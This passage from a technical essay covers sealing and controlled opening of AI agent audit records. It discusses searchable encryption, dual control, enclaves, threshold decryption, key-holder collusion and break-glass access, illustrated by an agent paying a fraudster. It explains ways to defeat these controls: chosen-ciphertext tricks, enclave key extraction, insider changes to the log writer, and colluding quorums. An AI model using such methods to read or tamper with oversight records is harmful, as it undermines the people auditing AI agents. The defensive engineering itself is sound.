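The trusted machine can read everything, and so can whoever runs it. If the vendor runs it in the same building, under the same administrators, the separation is mostly nominal.

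### Searching a sealed log

Both methods work only if the reviewer knows which entry to ask for. After a fraud, investigators often start with a name or an account number and need to find the runs that contain it. Decrypting the whole archive to search it would defeat the purpose of sealing it.

*Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) describes an encrypted log that an investigator can search for one word at a time. An escrow agent (a party that holds a secret on behalf of others) decides on each request. If it approves, it issues a search capability, a small key that works only for that word.

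The public-key version uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. The escrow agent holds a master secret and can use it to calculate the private key for any text. When the log writer saves an entry, it encrypts the entry under a new random key and picks out the keywords. For each keyword, it encrypts the entry key and a fixed marker together, using the keyword as the public key.

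An investigator who wants every entry about account 40718265 asks the escrow agent for the private key for that number. The investigator then tries to decrypt each package in the log with that key. Most attempts produce gibberish. If the marker appears, the entry contains the number, and the decrypted package also contains the key to read the entry.

The choice of search word determines which entries are opened. A search for the fraudster's account number would find the fraudulent email and the payment order, and in a log shared by several customers it would find other victims. A search for "Northgate" would also open the carpenter's message, which mentions the delivery. A custodian could reduce this risk by putting a run identifier in each package instead of the entry key. The search would then show only where to look, and opening an entry would need a separate approval.

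In a search, the escrow agent learns who is looking for what but doesn't need to see the log. The investigator reads the matching entries and learns that the other entries don't have the keyword. Anyone who holds only the stored log sees how many keywords each entry has. Green's slides on the design add that handing the search to somebody else has the practical advantage of saving the key holder the work.

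Waters and colleagues also describe a faster version in which the writer and the escrow agent share a secret. This is a poor fit for a machine that an attacker may capture. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* explains that an attacker who captures the server gets all of such a system's keying material. That paper also limits each search to approved keywords in approved periods. Otherwise, a capability for "Northgate" would work on every entry in the log, including those from years ago.

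Keyword search has not become a standard part of logging. *SELL v1.0* (Jalali and Davenport, 2019) presented a software library for it fifteen years after the Waters paper, and still described the library as the first practical system to combine confidentiality with proof that a log is genuine and complete. The log's writer must also choose the keywords in advance, and investigators can't search for any others. An agent's reasoning text or a web page has no obvious list of keywords, so indexing a few structured fields, such as account numbers, web addresses and tool names, is probably the most useful compromise for agent records.

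### Two people for one opening

All of these designs move the power to open records from an administrator to a key holder or an escrow agent. If that is one person, they could still read the records out of curiosity, as the administrator could before.

The usual remedy is dual control, a rule that no one can complete an action alone. The US standards body NIST includes it in Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. Control AC-3(2), called dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve privileged commands or other actions that the organisation chooses. Control AU-9(5) requires the same for moving or deleting audit information, which would include most of an agent record.

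Neither AC-3(2) nor AU-9(5) specifically covers reading. An organisation that adopted only AU-9(5) would need two people to delete the invoice run but only one to read it. To require two people for reading as well, it has to add the opening of sealed records to its list of actions under AC-3(2). NIST leaves both controls out of its baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so a custodian can follow a baseline and have neither. In its guidance on AC-3(2), NIST suggests rotating the people who approve, to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two people when an emergency needs an immediate response.

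If the custodian enforces the rule with software that counts approvals, an administrator who controls the software can set the required number to one. Split knowledge prevents this by dividing a key into parts held by different people, so that no one can learn anything about the whole key from one part.

To split a key K between two people, a computer picks a random string R of the same length and combines it with K using the bitwise exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. One person gets R and the other gets K ⊕ R. Each part alone is random noise, but combining them with the same operation gives back K. An administrator can't waive the need for the second part, because K can't be recovered from only one.

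A system can have dual control without split knowledge. For example, a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys) may require smart cards from two officers before it decrypts anything, even though neither officer knows any part of the key. If the key is instead split into two parts, someone has to combine them on a machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep a copy of the key. Losing either part also makes the record permanently unreadable, which is one reason to use schemes in which any k of n holders can open it.

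### Keys that a processor releases

A custodian can also leave the check to hardware. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer's memory that the processor isolates and usually encrypts, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The processor signs a statement of exactly which program is running there, a procedure called remote attestation.

For the invoice run, the program in the enclave would contain the opening policy, which requires a valid case number that covers the run, signed approvals from two named people, and an unexpired time limit. The key holder checks the processor's signature and compares the program's fingerprint with that of the agreed version. If both checks pass, it sends the private key into the enclave over an encrypted channel. For each request after that, the enclave checks the approvals, unwraps one entry key and sends it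 to the reviewer, and no person ever holds the private key.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) keeps passwords and access tokens away from the agent by having a broker, a separate program, use them on its behalf. With this system, the bank token in the invoice run would never have entered the record. The basic design assumes that no attacker has root access, meaning full control of the machine. To deal with an attacker who does, Jin and colleagues suggest moving key management and policy checks into an attested enclave.

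Enclaves still require a good deal of trust. The custodian's customers must trust the processor's maker, which certifies the signing keys, and whoever reviewed the policy program. They must also trust whoever can approve a new version, because a program with the two-approval rule removed will still pass attestation if the key holder accepts its fingerprint. The enclave needs a trustworthy clock to enforce time limits, and it cannot verify whether the two people who signed had read the request.

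The hardware itself can be attacked. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a cheap home-made device between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that Intel's and AMD's enclaves depend on, including attestation keys. The attack needs physical access to the server. This requirement protects a customer against a remote hacker, but less so against a custodian that owns the building.

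### What an attacker can still do

The table compares the designs assuming that someone other than the custodian runs the key holder, the trusted machine or the escrow agent.

| Design | Insider with an administrator's rights | Intruder who captures the log writer | Custodian under a court order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions only | Reads everything | Reads whatever the writer's login can open | Can produce everything |
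| Encryption with the key on the same machine | Reads everything | Reads everything | Can produce everything |
| Wrapped entry keys | Reads new entries by altering the writer | Reads new entries until somebody evicts the intruder | Needs the key holder to open old entries |
| Evolving keys (Schneier and Kelsey) | Reads new entries by altering the writer | Can calculate new keys until a fresh log starts | Needs the trusted machine to open old entries |
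| Keyword search, public-key version (Waters and colleagues) | Reads new entries by altering the writer | Reads new entries until somebody evicts the intruder | Needs the escrow agent's approval for each word |
| Enclave with a stated policy | As with wrapped keys, unless the insider gets a weaker policy approved or attacks the chip | Reads new entries until somebody evicts the intruder | Can open what the policy allows, or more if it controls the policy |

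Sealing protects existing records much better than future ones. An intruder who spent two days in the vendor's log writer, as long as Cathedral had in Anthropic's business software, would see only the records written in those two days. But an insider who can install a new version of the writer can make it save a readable copy of every later record, without having to attack the encryption. The custodian should therefore require two people to approve changes to the writer's code, as well as two to approve an opening.

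None of the designs stops someone who controls the storage from deleting the record. They also may not protect the record from a court order, because a court may be able to order the key holder to help as well. An outside key holder mainly prevents the custodian from handing over old records secretly or on its own, and it provides no protection if it releases keys whenever the custodian asks.

### The objection to keeping keys at all

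Many security experts distrust any system in which a third party can decrypt other people's data. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argue against such systems in *Keys Under Doormats*, written when American and British officials wanted companies to guarantee them access to encrypted messages. Its fifteen authors include Schneier, as well as Green, whose slides explain the Waters design.

They made three main arguments against such exceptional access. It would undo forward secrecy, the practice of deleting keys straight after use so that a key stolen today can't open last year's messages. It would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. The stored keys would also become a target, because one break-in could expose a huge number of people. Attackers have exploited built-in access before. In 2004 and 2005, for example, unknown attackers used the wiretapping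 functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

Each argument has some force against sealed agent records. Schneier and Kelsey's log writer deletes its keys after use, but the trusted machine keeps A₀ and can rebuild them all. Capabilities, enclaves and approval checks add a lot of code. The vendor's private key could decrypt years of email, payment records and reasoning from all its customers, so it would attract a thief much more than one joinery firm's mailbox would.

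The best reply is that the vendor already handles the plaintext, because an agent has to read an email to act on it and runs on the vendor's machines. Without a seal, the vendor would probably keep that text in an ordinary log, so sealing the log takes access away from people who would otherwise have had it. Exceptional access to private messages is different because the company that carries a message between two people need never be able to read it, so granting access removes a protection those people had.

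This is convincing when the alternative is an unsealed archive, but not when the alternative is no archive. The vendor's software needs the carpenter's email in readable form for a few minutes, and a customer with a genuine zero-retention agreement can expect it to be deleted afterwards. A sealed copy kept for two years therefore adds a risk, and its key is the kind of target that Abelson and colleagues describe. The custodian has to justify keeping the copy by what people may learn from it, and can't claim that the customer has lost nothing.

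The reply also fails if the custodian never handles the plaintext, as when an agent runs entirely on the user's computer with a local model. Requiring such an agent to send its record to a vendor, sealed under a key that somebody else holds, would be exceptional access in the original sense. An outside key holder raises a similar problem. It never saw the joinery firm's emails before, and if it serves fifty vendors, a break-in threatens the customers of all fifty.

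A custodian can keep the encrypted records and the private keys with different organisations, so that a thief has to break into both. If each customer has a separate key pair for each month, a stolen private key opens only one customer's records for one month. Destroying that key when the retention period ends makes those records unreadable, even in forgotten backups. A two-year archive for 200 customers needs 4,800 private keys, which software can easily manage. But separate keys give little protection if one employee of the key holder can use all of them.

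## Splitting the key among several holders

A key split between two people becomes useless if either loses their part. A threshold scheme instead gives shares of the key to n holders and lets any k of them decrypt together. With a 2-of-3 scheme, one dishonest holder cannot open a record alone, and the vendor in the invoice case can still open one when a holder is ill or has lost a share.

### Points on a line

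The usual way to make the shares is a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points fix a straight line, but countless lines run through one point. For a threshold of two, the dealer (whoever splits the secret) draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder one other point on it. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to fix:

f(z) = s + a₁z + a₂z² + … + aₖ₋₁zᵏ⁻¹ (mod q)

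The constant term s is the secret, and the other coefficients are random. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime q. Holder i gets the share xᵢ = f(i).

Suppose q is 11, the secret is 7 and the dealer picks a slope of 3. At z = 1, 2 and 3, the line 7 + 3z equals 10, 13 and 16. Dividing by 11 leaves remainders of 10, 2 and 5, which are the three holders' shares. Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at z = 1. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits that share, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so holder 1 can't learn anything about the secret from the share, even with more computing power.

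Two holders recover the secret by multiplying each share by a number called a Lagrange weight and adding the results. The weight depends only on who takes part:

λᵢ = the product of j / (j − i) over every other participant j (mod q)

For holders 1 and 3, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The weights are therefore 7 and 5. The sum 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 is 95, which leaves a remainder of 7.

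As with a key split in two, whoever controls the computer that combines the holders' shares can keep the full key and use it to open the whole archive, even if the holders agreed to open only one email.

### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Threshold decryption avoids this. A common form uses ElGamal, a public-key encryption system. Much of the practical experience with split keys comes from online elections, where trustees hold the keys. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, who write about these trustees in *REACTIVE*, say that election software has overwhelmingly adopted ElGamal for encrypting ballots.

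ElGamal works with powers of a number g modulo a prime p, here with g = 2 and p = 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the exponents use the same modulo-11 arithmetic as the shares. The 2-of-3 example runs as follows.

1. The public key is h = gˢ. Since 2⁷ is 128, h is 13.
2. To encrypt the message m = 3, the log writer picks a random r = 4. It calculates c₁ = gʳ = 16 and c₂ = m × hʳ. The term 13⁴ leaves 18, and 3 × 18 leaves 8, so the ciphertext is (16, 8).
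3. Each participating holder raises c₁ to the power of their share. Holder 1 gets 16¹⁰, which leaves 13 (its match with the public key is a coincidence). Holder 3 gets 16⁵, which leaves 6.
4. A combiner, which can be the safety reviewer's own computer, raises each contribution to its Lagrange weight and multiplies them. 13⁷ leaves 9 and 6⁵ leaves 2, so the product is 18.
5. The combiner divides 8 by 18 modulo 23 and gets 3, because 18 × 3 leaves 8.

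The number 18 masks the message. Anyone with the private key could calculate it as 16⁷. The combiner gets the same value because the weighted shares add up in the exponent, where 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 is again 7.

But the combiner receives only 13 and 6, not the 7 or the shares 10 and 5. Those two numbers remove the mask from this one ciphertext and are useless for the next. Recovering the share 10 from 13 means finding which power of 16 gives 13. That is easy with eleven candidates, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on an ordinary computer with numbers of the size used in practice. The holders therefore keep control over every opening, including the second email that the reviewer asks for on Thursday.

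A faulty or hostile holder can spoil the result. If holder 3 sends 7 instead of 6, the combiner gets a wrong result and can't tell which holder caused it. Most uses therefore call for a robust scheme, as Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. In a robust scheme, each holder attaches a proof that the contribution came from the right share, so the combiner can discard a bad contribution and ask holder 2 instead.

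### One wrapped key at a time

In a sealed log, the "message" is the key to one entry, not the email itself, and the holders' joint public key replaces the single key holder's public key. The log writer wraps entry keys as before and needs no information about the private key being split.

With plain ElGamal, a reviewer can trick the holders into helping to unlock a record they have refused to open. Suppose they have refused to open the carpenter's email, whose wrapped key is (16, 8). The reviewer doubles the 16, which leaves 9, and submits 9 as part of some harmless item. If two holders help, their combined result is 4. Dividing 4 by the public key, 13, gives 18, which is the mask on the email's key.

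Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, because the attacker learns about one ciphertext by getting another decrypted. Boneh and colleagues do not cover such attacks in their paper but acknowledge that many applications need protection from them. In protected versions, the log writer attaches a proof that it made the ciphertext itself, and the holders reject any ciphertext without a valid proof.

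The same proof can cover the tier label. When the key is split, no holder can look inside the wrapped package before contributing, so none could check a label kept there, as a single key holder could. The writer can instead leave the label readable and tie it to the ciphertext, so that a relabelled entry fails the check.

### Making a key without a dealer

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows the secret and could keep a copy. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the threshold protocols that election organisers have deployed all follow a design by Torben Pedersen in which every holder deals out shares of a small secret of their own.

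The table shows how three holders could generate the key in the example. Each picks a private line, sends every other holder one point on it, and keeps one point. Each also publishes 2 raised to each of the line's coefficients, modulo 23.

| | Private line | For holder 1 | For holder 2 | For holder 3 | Publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder 1 | 4 + 5z | 9 | 3 | 8 | 16 and 9 |
| Holder 2 | 1 + z | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
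| Holder 3 | 2 + 8z | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 and 3 |
| Sum (mod 11) | 7 + 3z, which nobody sees | 10 | 2 | 5 | |

Each holder adds up a column to get a share of the combined secret, 7. Multiplying the first published number in each row, 16 × 2 × 4, gives the public key, 13.

Holders can also use the published numbers to check what they receive. Holder 3 gets an 8 from holder 1 and calculates 2⁸, which leaves 3. Holder 3 then uses the published 16 and 9 to calculate 16 × 9³, which also leaves 3, so the point is on holder 1's line.

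This check is enough only if most holders are honest. Benaloh and colleagues show how a dishonest majority can defeat it. One dishonest holder waits for the others to publish their numbers, then chooses its own so that the joint public key matches a private key it already knows. An earlier paper on election keys overlooked this problem and claimed security for any threshold. The remedy is to make every holder either prove they know their own secret or commit to their numbers before seeing anyone else's.

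Doing without a dealer also takes more work. The holders must meet or come back for several rounds, and they need private, authenticated channels. If every holder's key is required, generating the keys takes about a dozen lines of Python, which an expert can read during the ceremony. But Benaloh and colleagues doubt that even an expert would be comfortable reviewing a full threshold protocol on the spot.

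### Choosing k and n

A custodian choosing k and n needs to estimate how often a holder will be unavailable and how likely a holder is to be compromised, whether by theft, bribery, pressure or curiosity. Let u be the chance that a given holder can't respond to a request, and c the chance that a given holder's share is compromised. If the holders are independent of each other, then

P(blocked opening) = Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n

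P(secret opening) = Σ C(n, j) cʲ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders out of n. The table uses invented rates of u = 0.10 and c = 0.05.

| Scheme | Blocked opening | Secret opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One holder | 10% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |

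With a fixed number of holders, raising k makes secret openings rarer and blocked openings more common. Adding holders while raising k can make both rarer. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 does this, but it requires finding and training two more people.

A blocked opening often means waiting until a holder is back from holiday, and at 2.8% it affects about one request in 36. A secret opening can't be undone, and once k shares are in the wrong hands, every record sealed under that key is exposed. This is a reason to set k fairly high, unless a delay is itself dangerous, as it is while the agent might still pay the fraudster again.

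Shares leak over time, so c grows with the life of the key. Holders can slow this by refreshing their shares. Together they generate a new line that passes through the origin, such as 4z, and each holder adds its value at their own position to their old share. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, and the secret is still 7. A thief who took holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 3's after it has points on two different lines, which give the wrong secret. This works only if the holders delete their old shares.

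### The election that nobody could count

In late 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who invent these schemes, was unable to decrypt the votes in its own election. Members had voted through Helios, an online voting system, with the three members of the election committee as trustees. The key was 3-of-3, so decryption needed all three trustees and no two could collude to read individual votes. Then one trustee permanently lost their private key. According to IACR (2025), this was an honest mistake, and it made the result technically impossible to obtain.

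The association voided the vote and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. heise online's *WTF* reports that the ballot was to fill seven posts. The trustee resigned, and the association appointed a replacement. It also announced that it would move to a 2-of-3 threshold and give trustees a written procedure to follow before and during an election.

At the invented rates in the table, that change would cut the chance of a blocked opening from 27% to 2.8% and raise the chance of a secret opening from 0.01% to 0.73%. The association could repeat its election in a month with the same voters and candidates, but a custodian can't repeat the invoice run, so it has even less reason to choose a scheme that requires every share.

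Benaloh and colleagues had already pointed out that Helios's key generation is more fragile than a single key, because losing any one share makes decryption impossible. They described a simple fix in which three trustees sit round a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees together then hold all three keys.

The organiser and the technology supplier also have a strong incentive to obtain copies of all the keys, purely as insurance. Benaloh and colleagues observe that when a volunteer trustee loses a key, people will probably blame the organiser and supplier more than the trustee. A vendor that has promised its customers an investigation after every fraud would have the same incentive.

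### Holders who fail together

The percentages in the table are correct only if the holders act independently. Suppose two of the three holders in a 2-of-3 scheme work for the same company and follow its instructions. If the 10% and 5% rates apply to the company as a whole, the chance of a blocked opening is 10% and the chance of a secret opening is 5%, the same as with one holder. The outside holder makes no difference because the company can open records alone and block any opening. In a 3-of-5 scheme with two holders at one company, the figures are the same as in a 2-of-3 scheme with independent holders.

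Shared software can be worse, because a single flaw in it may expose every holder's share. Suppose the chance of this is 2%, and other causes account for the rest of each holder's 5% risk. The chance of a secret opening is then 2.3% for 2-of-3 and 2.0% for 3-of-5, and no choice of k and n can bring it below 2%.

If all the holders are in the same country, one court or police force may be able to compel them all to give up their shares of the key. Spreading the holders over several countries makes a forced opening harder, but it can also slow down a legitimate one.

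The elections that Benaloh and colleagues review show how easily a split key becomes a single key. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees were ordinary citizens who used devices that officials gave them with the software already installed. The election administrator kept the devices in safes. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but officials had also exported the keys to thumb drives and put those in the same safe.

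Swiss Post holds four keys for Switzerland's online votes on machines running four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one system doesn't expose them all. Expert teams run the machines, but they all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority. The cantons hold further keys, which may add independence unless their staff simply run software that Swiss Post supplies.

Trustees also tend to decrypt whatever they are asked to. Benaloh and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would notice if a curious authority asked for a few extra decryptions. Key holders for agent records would be in much the same position, because they would see only a case number, a run identifier and a tier label, and would have to trust that the request had really been approved.

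### When a quorum decrypts in private

Any k holders can agree to open records without telling anyone. They need a copy of the encrypted archive, but they can do the arithmetic on their own computers, which the custodian's access log doesn't cover. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024) that whoever shared out the secret can't tell that this has happened, let alone prove it. The main limit of every threshold scheme is that it makes secret openings harder to organise but can't reveal them.

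A quorum can also sell what it knows. Holders 1 and 3 can together work out the line 7 + 3z, and from it holder 2's share. Boneh and colleagues explain that the two could frame holder 2 by selling that share, or sell a master key that doesn't identify any holder.

Cryptographers have tried to make such sales traceable. Most of this work concerns groups of fewer than k holders, who can't decrypt alone but can sell a "reconstruction box", a program with their shares hidden inside that decrypts once the buyer supplies the missing ones. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, holders 1 and 2 might sell such a box. An investigator who obtains it can test it with one holder's contribution at a time. The box works with a contribution from holder 3, 4 or 5 but fails with one from holder 1 or 2, because it already contains their shares, so the failures identify the sellers.

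Real boxes may be harder to trace. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing in all previous schemes, and offers stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes that store earlier queries. Tracing can also conflict with other safeguards. If holders can publicly verify that their shares are genuine, a box can run the same check and reject a tracer's dummy shares, as *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes.

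Many earlier schemes also relied on a single tracer with a private key, another party a custodian would have to trust. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tracer with a threshold number of the holders themselves.

Groups of k or more holders are harder to trace. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) excludes them because such a group can rebuild the secret and leak it without leaving anything meaningful to trace. Boneh and colleagues give each holder a distinctive key, so that a decryption program built by such a group can be traced to at least one of its members. The tracer runs the program on specially prepared ciphertexts and observes what it does, without needing to read its code. In the main construction, holders' key shares are large.

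That would deter holders from selling a program, but they could sell decryption as a service instead. The buyer sends a ciphertext, and the quorum returns the text anonymously and shuts down if a request looks like a test. Boneh and colleagues argue that buyers may dislike the service because the sellers see the text first and can exploit it. This is a good argument for their main example, blockchain trades, where seconds count. It is less convincing for a rival timber merchant who wants to know what the joinery firm pays for oak, because the merchant would hardly care who else had seen the price.

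And if two holders read the carpenter's email out of curiosity, there is no program to test and no sale to trace.

A different approach gives colluding holders a reason to betray each other. In Dziembowski and colleagues' scheme, recovering the secret takes an enormous number of hash calculations, too many for the holders to run in a joint computation that hides their shares from one another. A successful illegal recovery therefore leaves at least one colluder with proof against another. That person can send the proof to a judge, such as a program on a blockchain, which confiscates the other's deposit. The scheme doesn't help if one person controls k shares, because no other colluder can report them. It also suits secrets with a release date, such as sealed bids, better than an agent archive that must stay closed for years while reviewers lawfully open parts of it.

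Colluders may also protect themselves against betrayal by binding their members to penalties for informing. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no scheme can be unconditionally secure against such groups, even if informing is anonymous and exposes everyone involved. The paper's protocol needs only a small deposit against ordinary collusion, but one roughly k times larger against these groups.

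None of this is ready for a custodian to rely on. Deposits are also an odd fit for holders such as an auditor and a law firm, which already stand to lose their reputations and contracts, though only if someone discovers their misconduct.

Hardware may offer more protection than human trustees. Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing the trustees with secure devices that each hold a share, log every decryption and publish a signed list of what they decrypted. Opening a record secretly would then require breaking into k devices, which should preferably come from different manufacturers. The devices decrypt whatever the administrator submits, so misuse can be detected only afterwards. If the devices are enclaves, someone who can restart one from a saved state may also be able to use the key without leaving a log entry. Benaloh and colleagues would therefore keep the enclaves running from the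 key's creation until its destruction, which is manageable for an election lasting a few weeks but harder for a two-year archive.

### Split keys for AI workloads

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects records of AI work by combining enclaves with a split key. The system is meant to let outsiders check that an operator ran the model it claims to have run, for example when an agent trades or settles a bet. The operator encrypts each request and output under the application's public key and posts them to a public data store with a signed receipt. Several servers hold Shamir shares of the private key.

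For a set period, anyone may challenge a result. If someone does, each member of a committee of verifiers starts an enclave that runs an approved program. The key servers check the enclave's attestation and send the enclave their shares of the private key. The enclave rebuilds the key in its memory, decrypts the record, runs the model again and compares the two outputs byte by byte, then erases the key. If fewer than two thirds of the committee find a match, the operator loses a deposit.

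The comparison works only if the same request always gives the same output, which is not normally true of language models. Alves and colleagues fixed the software and the source of randomness, and got identical results in all 10,000 test runs on one type of Nvidia processor. No results matched between two generations of processor. A custodian who wanted to rerun an old record would therefore have to keep the old hardware.

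This check is useful for agent records because it can resolve a dispute without opening them. The committee reports only whether the outputs match. If the joinery firm suspected its vendor of altering the log, the check could settle the matter without anybody reading the emails. It couldn't show why the agent paid the fraudster, because a faithful rerun would only repeat the mistake.

EigenAI splits the key for storage, but every enclave on the committee reassembles it for use. TEE.fail extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves, and a similar attack on any one of EigenAI's enclaves could expose every record encrypted under that key. With threshold decryption, the same attack on the combiner would expose only the entry the combiner was opening.

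Alves and colleagues limit the damage by changing the key periodically, and the servers do not release shares of retired keys. That works for short challenge periods, but an agent archive would need servers that still release those shares. Otherwise, the vendor could not open the invoice run when Northgate rang after five weeks.

The paper also lists the operator among the parties that never see readable text. It is hard to see how this could be true if the operator runs the model and encrypts the results itself, unless that work also happens in an enclave. The enclave check binds only servers that follow the rules, since any k servers could pool their shares on an ordinary computer. Alves and colleagues assume that fewer than k will collude.

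## Emergency access before approval

A split key is useful only if enough of its holders can be reached. A 10% chance that a holder is unavailable may be about right for office hours, but if the chance is 40% at two in the morning, a 2-of-3 scheme blocks 35% of openings and a 3-of-5 scheme blocks 32%. Ordinary approval has the same problem, because the manager who approves requests is also hard to reach at night.

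Break-glass access, which puts the approval after the opening, is meant for such hours.

### What counts as breaking the glass

Break-glass access lets a person open a restricted record alone, without waiting for the authoriser's approval, which is normally required. A written rule names the roles that may use it and the kinds of emergency that justify it. The opening must immediately alert someone else, and the person must later justify it to someone who can act on misuse.

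Urgent approval differs from break-glass access because the record stays closed until an authoriser agrees. If the vendor's safety manager answers the phone at 02:10 and agrees at 02:14, the engineer has used the ordinary procedure quickly. Urgent approval is the better choice whenever someone can answer in time, since a refusal still keeps the record closed. In some countries, urgent surveillance warrants are closer to break-glass access, because officials may start surveillance before a judge has ruled.

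Like emergency access, a back door lets one person in without approval, but no published rule allows it and nobody gets an alert. It might be a support login that bypasses the access log, or a copy of the private key in an engineer's desk. In practice, emergency access can differ little from a back door, for example if the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

Break-glass access is for the custodian's own staff. A police officer who rings at night with an emergency needs a different procedure.

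### The procedure

The vendor in the invoice case could set up break-glass access as follows, with invented time limits.

1. The engineer picks an emergency from a short list, describes it in a sentence and gives the incident number.
2. The engineer logs in again with a physical security key, even if a session is already open.
3. The engineer names the runs and fields needed. The system opens only those, and only if they fit the declared emergency.
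4. Before any text appears, the system alerts the safety manager, a second engineer and the customer's emergency contact.
5. Access ends after an hour. Another hour takes a new declaration, which sends a new alert.
6. By the end of the next working day, someone who had no part in the incident compares the log of the opening with the declared reason.
7. The reviewer records a verdict. A justified opening has no consequences for the engineer, a mistake leads to training or a clearer rule, and snooping leads to disciplinary action. An overdue review goes to the reviewer's own manager.

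Norwegian hospitals show how several of these steps can fail. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by the country's state auditor, covers tests of four hospital trusts in April and May 2014. The trusts had three levels of access. Normal access covered patients in active treatment. Exception access covered patients who were not yet admitted, had gone home or were in another department. Emergency access covered all patients in physical health, mental health and addiction care. Exception and emergency access required a reason, but the software in all four trusts accepted any word or character. Staff also told the auditors that the preset reasons did not fit their work.

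In two trusts, employees had borrowed each other's logins, so access could be logged under the wrong person's name. Exception access lasted one hour in Oslo and 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. At the North Norway hospital, one employee's exception also opened the record to colleagues in other departments for the full 24 hours. The hospital gave emergency access to nurses, secretaries and care assistants as well as doctors.

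The trusts did get some things right. In Bergen and North Norway, the reason an employee chose affected how much of the record they could see, as in the third step above. North Norway was also the only trust that could tell the auditors what had happened to staff after breaches involving patient records. It had recorded 22 breaches in three years, dismissed two people and given nine a written warning.

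### Optimistic security and the American rules

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that security systems rarely account for the risk of refusing access. He sorted users' actions into legitimate ones, which the system allows; dangerous ones, which it forbids; and questionable ones, which may be justified but need more rights than the user has. In his example of a questionable action, an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds the printer settings broken and can't reach the administrator. An "optimistic" system lets the employee repair the settings, logs every change and keeps what is needed to undo it.

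Povey presented the wider idea as "optimistic security" at a workshop that September. According to Zurko, in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, Povey began with a hospital on a stormy night. The only bridge is down, the system denies the night staff information they need but can't normally see, and the patient dies. Povey required questionable actions to be accountable, auditable and recoverable. Zurko notes that the technique assumes a large population of benign, cooperative users.

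Break-glass access to agent records can't meet the third requirement. An administrator can restore a printer setting, but an engineer who has read about the carpenter's operation will still know about it after the access ends. This kind of access therefore has to rely on deterrence and on opening very little.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, makes emergency access compulsory. Section 164.312(a)(2)(ii) of its security rule requires "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical safeguards*, 2009). The continuously updated online version, eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, still marks this as required. Health.mil's *Access Controls* (2022), which interprets the rule for the US military health system, calls for both technical procedures and documented instructions. The provision does not prescribe break-glass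 access, so a hospital could also comply by having an authoriser on call all night.

The equivalent for US federal agencies is control AC-3(10), "audited override", in NIST's *SP 800-53*. *Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, from myctrl.tools, reproduces the full text, which leaves each organisation to define the conditions and roles. The guidance gives threats to human life and events that threaten the organisation's critical work as examples of when an override may be necessary. The control requires an audit record but doesn't mention an alarm, an expiry time or a deadline for review, so an organisation could satisfy it while leaving out half of the vendor's seven steps.

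### An agent that is still paying at 02:00

Suppose the joinery firm's agent works through a month of invoices overnight and makes one payment every ten minutes. By 02:00 the account-number check has flagged the last three payments. If the agent continued until the vendor's office opened at 08:30, it would make 39 more. The on-call engineer has standing access to tier 1 only.

| Time | Action | What the engineer reads |
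| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:00 | The flags wake the engineer | Run identifiers, times, tool names (tier 1) |
| 02:03 | The engineer pauses the agent and revokes its bank token | Token fingerprint (tier 1) |
| 02:07 | The engineer checks that no payment calls have followed | Times and tool names (tier 1) |
| 02:08 | The engineer rings the firm's emergency contact and the safety manager, but neither answers | Nothing new |
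| 02:20 | The engineer breaks the glass | Payment orders from the three flagged runs (tier 3) |
| 02:26 | The engineer gives the bank's fraud desk the accounts, amounts and references | The same payment orders |
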